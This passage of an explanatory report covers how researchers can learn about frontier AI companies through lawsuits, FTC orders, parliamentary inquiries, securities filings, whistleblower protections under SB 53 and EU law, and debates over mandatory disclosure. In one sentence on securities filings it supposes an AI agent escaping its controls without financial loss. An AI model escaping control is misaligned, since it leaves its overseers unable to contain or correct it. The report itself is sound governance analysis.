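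OpenAI disputes this account. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. He also said that the suit singled out OpenAI over something every major AI lab had identified. The state has an interest in making OpenAI look secretive, and OpenAI has the opposite interest, so the unanswered questions would be better evidence if either side published them.

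If the case goes to trial, more of OpenAI's records could become public. The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing the company over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and vulnerable adults. Those cases could reveal evidence on emotional dependence and addictive design, topics that researchers hardly study, according to Strauss and colleagues.

### Other official inquiries

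The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. In a report published a year later, FTC staff explained how the deals worked, including how some required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, but left out many confidential figures. The law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets, and information it compels companies to provide is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

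In September 2025, the FTC sent similar orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children and how they measure it after release. A report on the answers could give researchers a rare comparison between companies, since all seven had to answer the same questions.

Legislators have more freedom to publish what they collect. In 2018, a British parliamentary committee obtained internal Facebook documents from the founder of a company that was suing Facebook, and published about 250 pages even though a California court had sealed them. Committees seldom publish sealed documents and more often question executives at hearings. Researchers can help by suggesting questions with numerical answers.

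### Documents for investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a detailed description of its business, finances and risks. Investors can sue if the document leaves out or misstates something important, so it is often more reliable than a blog post.

Suppliers' documents can be useful too. Before listing its shares in March 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, disclosed a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. The prospectuses of the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, include figures for their spending on research and computing.

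A researcher could turn such spending into a rough estimate of compute. Suppose a developer reports spending $1 billion on computing for research and training in one year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 500 million chip-hours. If the final training run took 10% of them, as Epoch estimates for OpenAI in 2024, it used about 50 million. But that share is a guess for any other company, and a share of 30% would triple the result.

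Securities filings are meant to inform investors about what could affect a company's share price. They may therefore omit a test result showing that a model has dangerous biological knowledge, or an agent's escape that caused no financial loss. Companies can also ask to remove sensitive terms from the contracts they file.

### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but not for telling a researcher. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have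 dismissed them anyway.

This part of SB 53 would not protect an employee who shared information with METR outside an agreed evaluation, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI's management. That is true whatever the facts about the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. An older statute separately protects other Californian employees who report a breach of the law, but it too mainly covers reports to authorities and managers.

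Whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but outsiders will get a yearly anonymised summary of them from the state attorney general, starting in 2027. A report could also lead to a lawsuit, and the attorney general's office has asked anyone with information relevant to the OpenAI case to come forward.

EU law offers wider protection in one respect. Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they can protect someone who goes public, for instance if that person reported the problem to an authority that failed to act, or reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger. A researcher who hears from a worried employee should suggest that the employee get independent legal advice before the researcher reads any documents, because the employee could lose their job over a mistake about which law applies.

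### Is mandatory disclosure worth it?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest official argument for requiring disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to standards set by policymakers and independent parties can check it. The report argues that the industry has not settled on norms of openness by itself, and that better information would help consumers choose between products, the public judge companies' claims, and legislators write later laws.

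Bommasani and colleagues name four areas in which the public knows too little: how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, their tests before release, and the effects of their models on society. SB 53, which passed three months after their report, mainly covers safety practices and tests, and leaves out much of the information that governance researchers lack. They also recommended a safe harbour for outside testers, which SB 53 doesn't provide.

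Critics can object that such laws produce paperwork rather than useful information. A company's lawyers have an incentive to write the vaguest document that complies, and a legislature can't easily define in advance what a useful disclosure would contain. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, which a company can satisfy with a few generic paragraphs. SB 53 has the same weakness. Developers write the frameworks they then have to follow, so a company that makes strict commitments takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

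The transparency index also received empty answers, and its team solved much of the problem by asking more precise questions. A legislature could likewise require a number where it now accepts a description.

Companies also object that disclosure leaks secrets. xAI sued California at the end of 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would force it to reveal trade secrets about its training data. Publishing only totals would carry much less of this risk. Even confidential reports could leak, since hackers may target the agency that holds them. The California legislature justified its public-records exemption partly by saying that disclosing incident reports could threaten public safety. That concern hardly justifies withholding the date of an incident, or its cause once the company has fixed the problem.

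The most worrying objection, raised earlier about incident counts, is that disclosure can hurt the companies that look hardest for incidents. OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80 incidents, and that number then featured prominently in the case against it. SB 53 makes this problem worse because its reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, yet it sets no minimum standard for looking. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring companies to search their test records regularly.

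California could soon change some of this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definition of a frontier model. It must consider academics' views and whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. They often can't at present. The simplest remedy would be to add total training compute to the report that developers already have to publish with each model.
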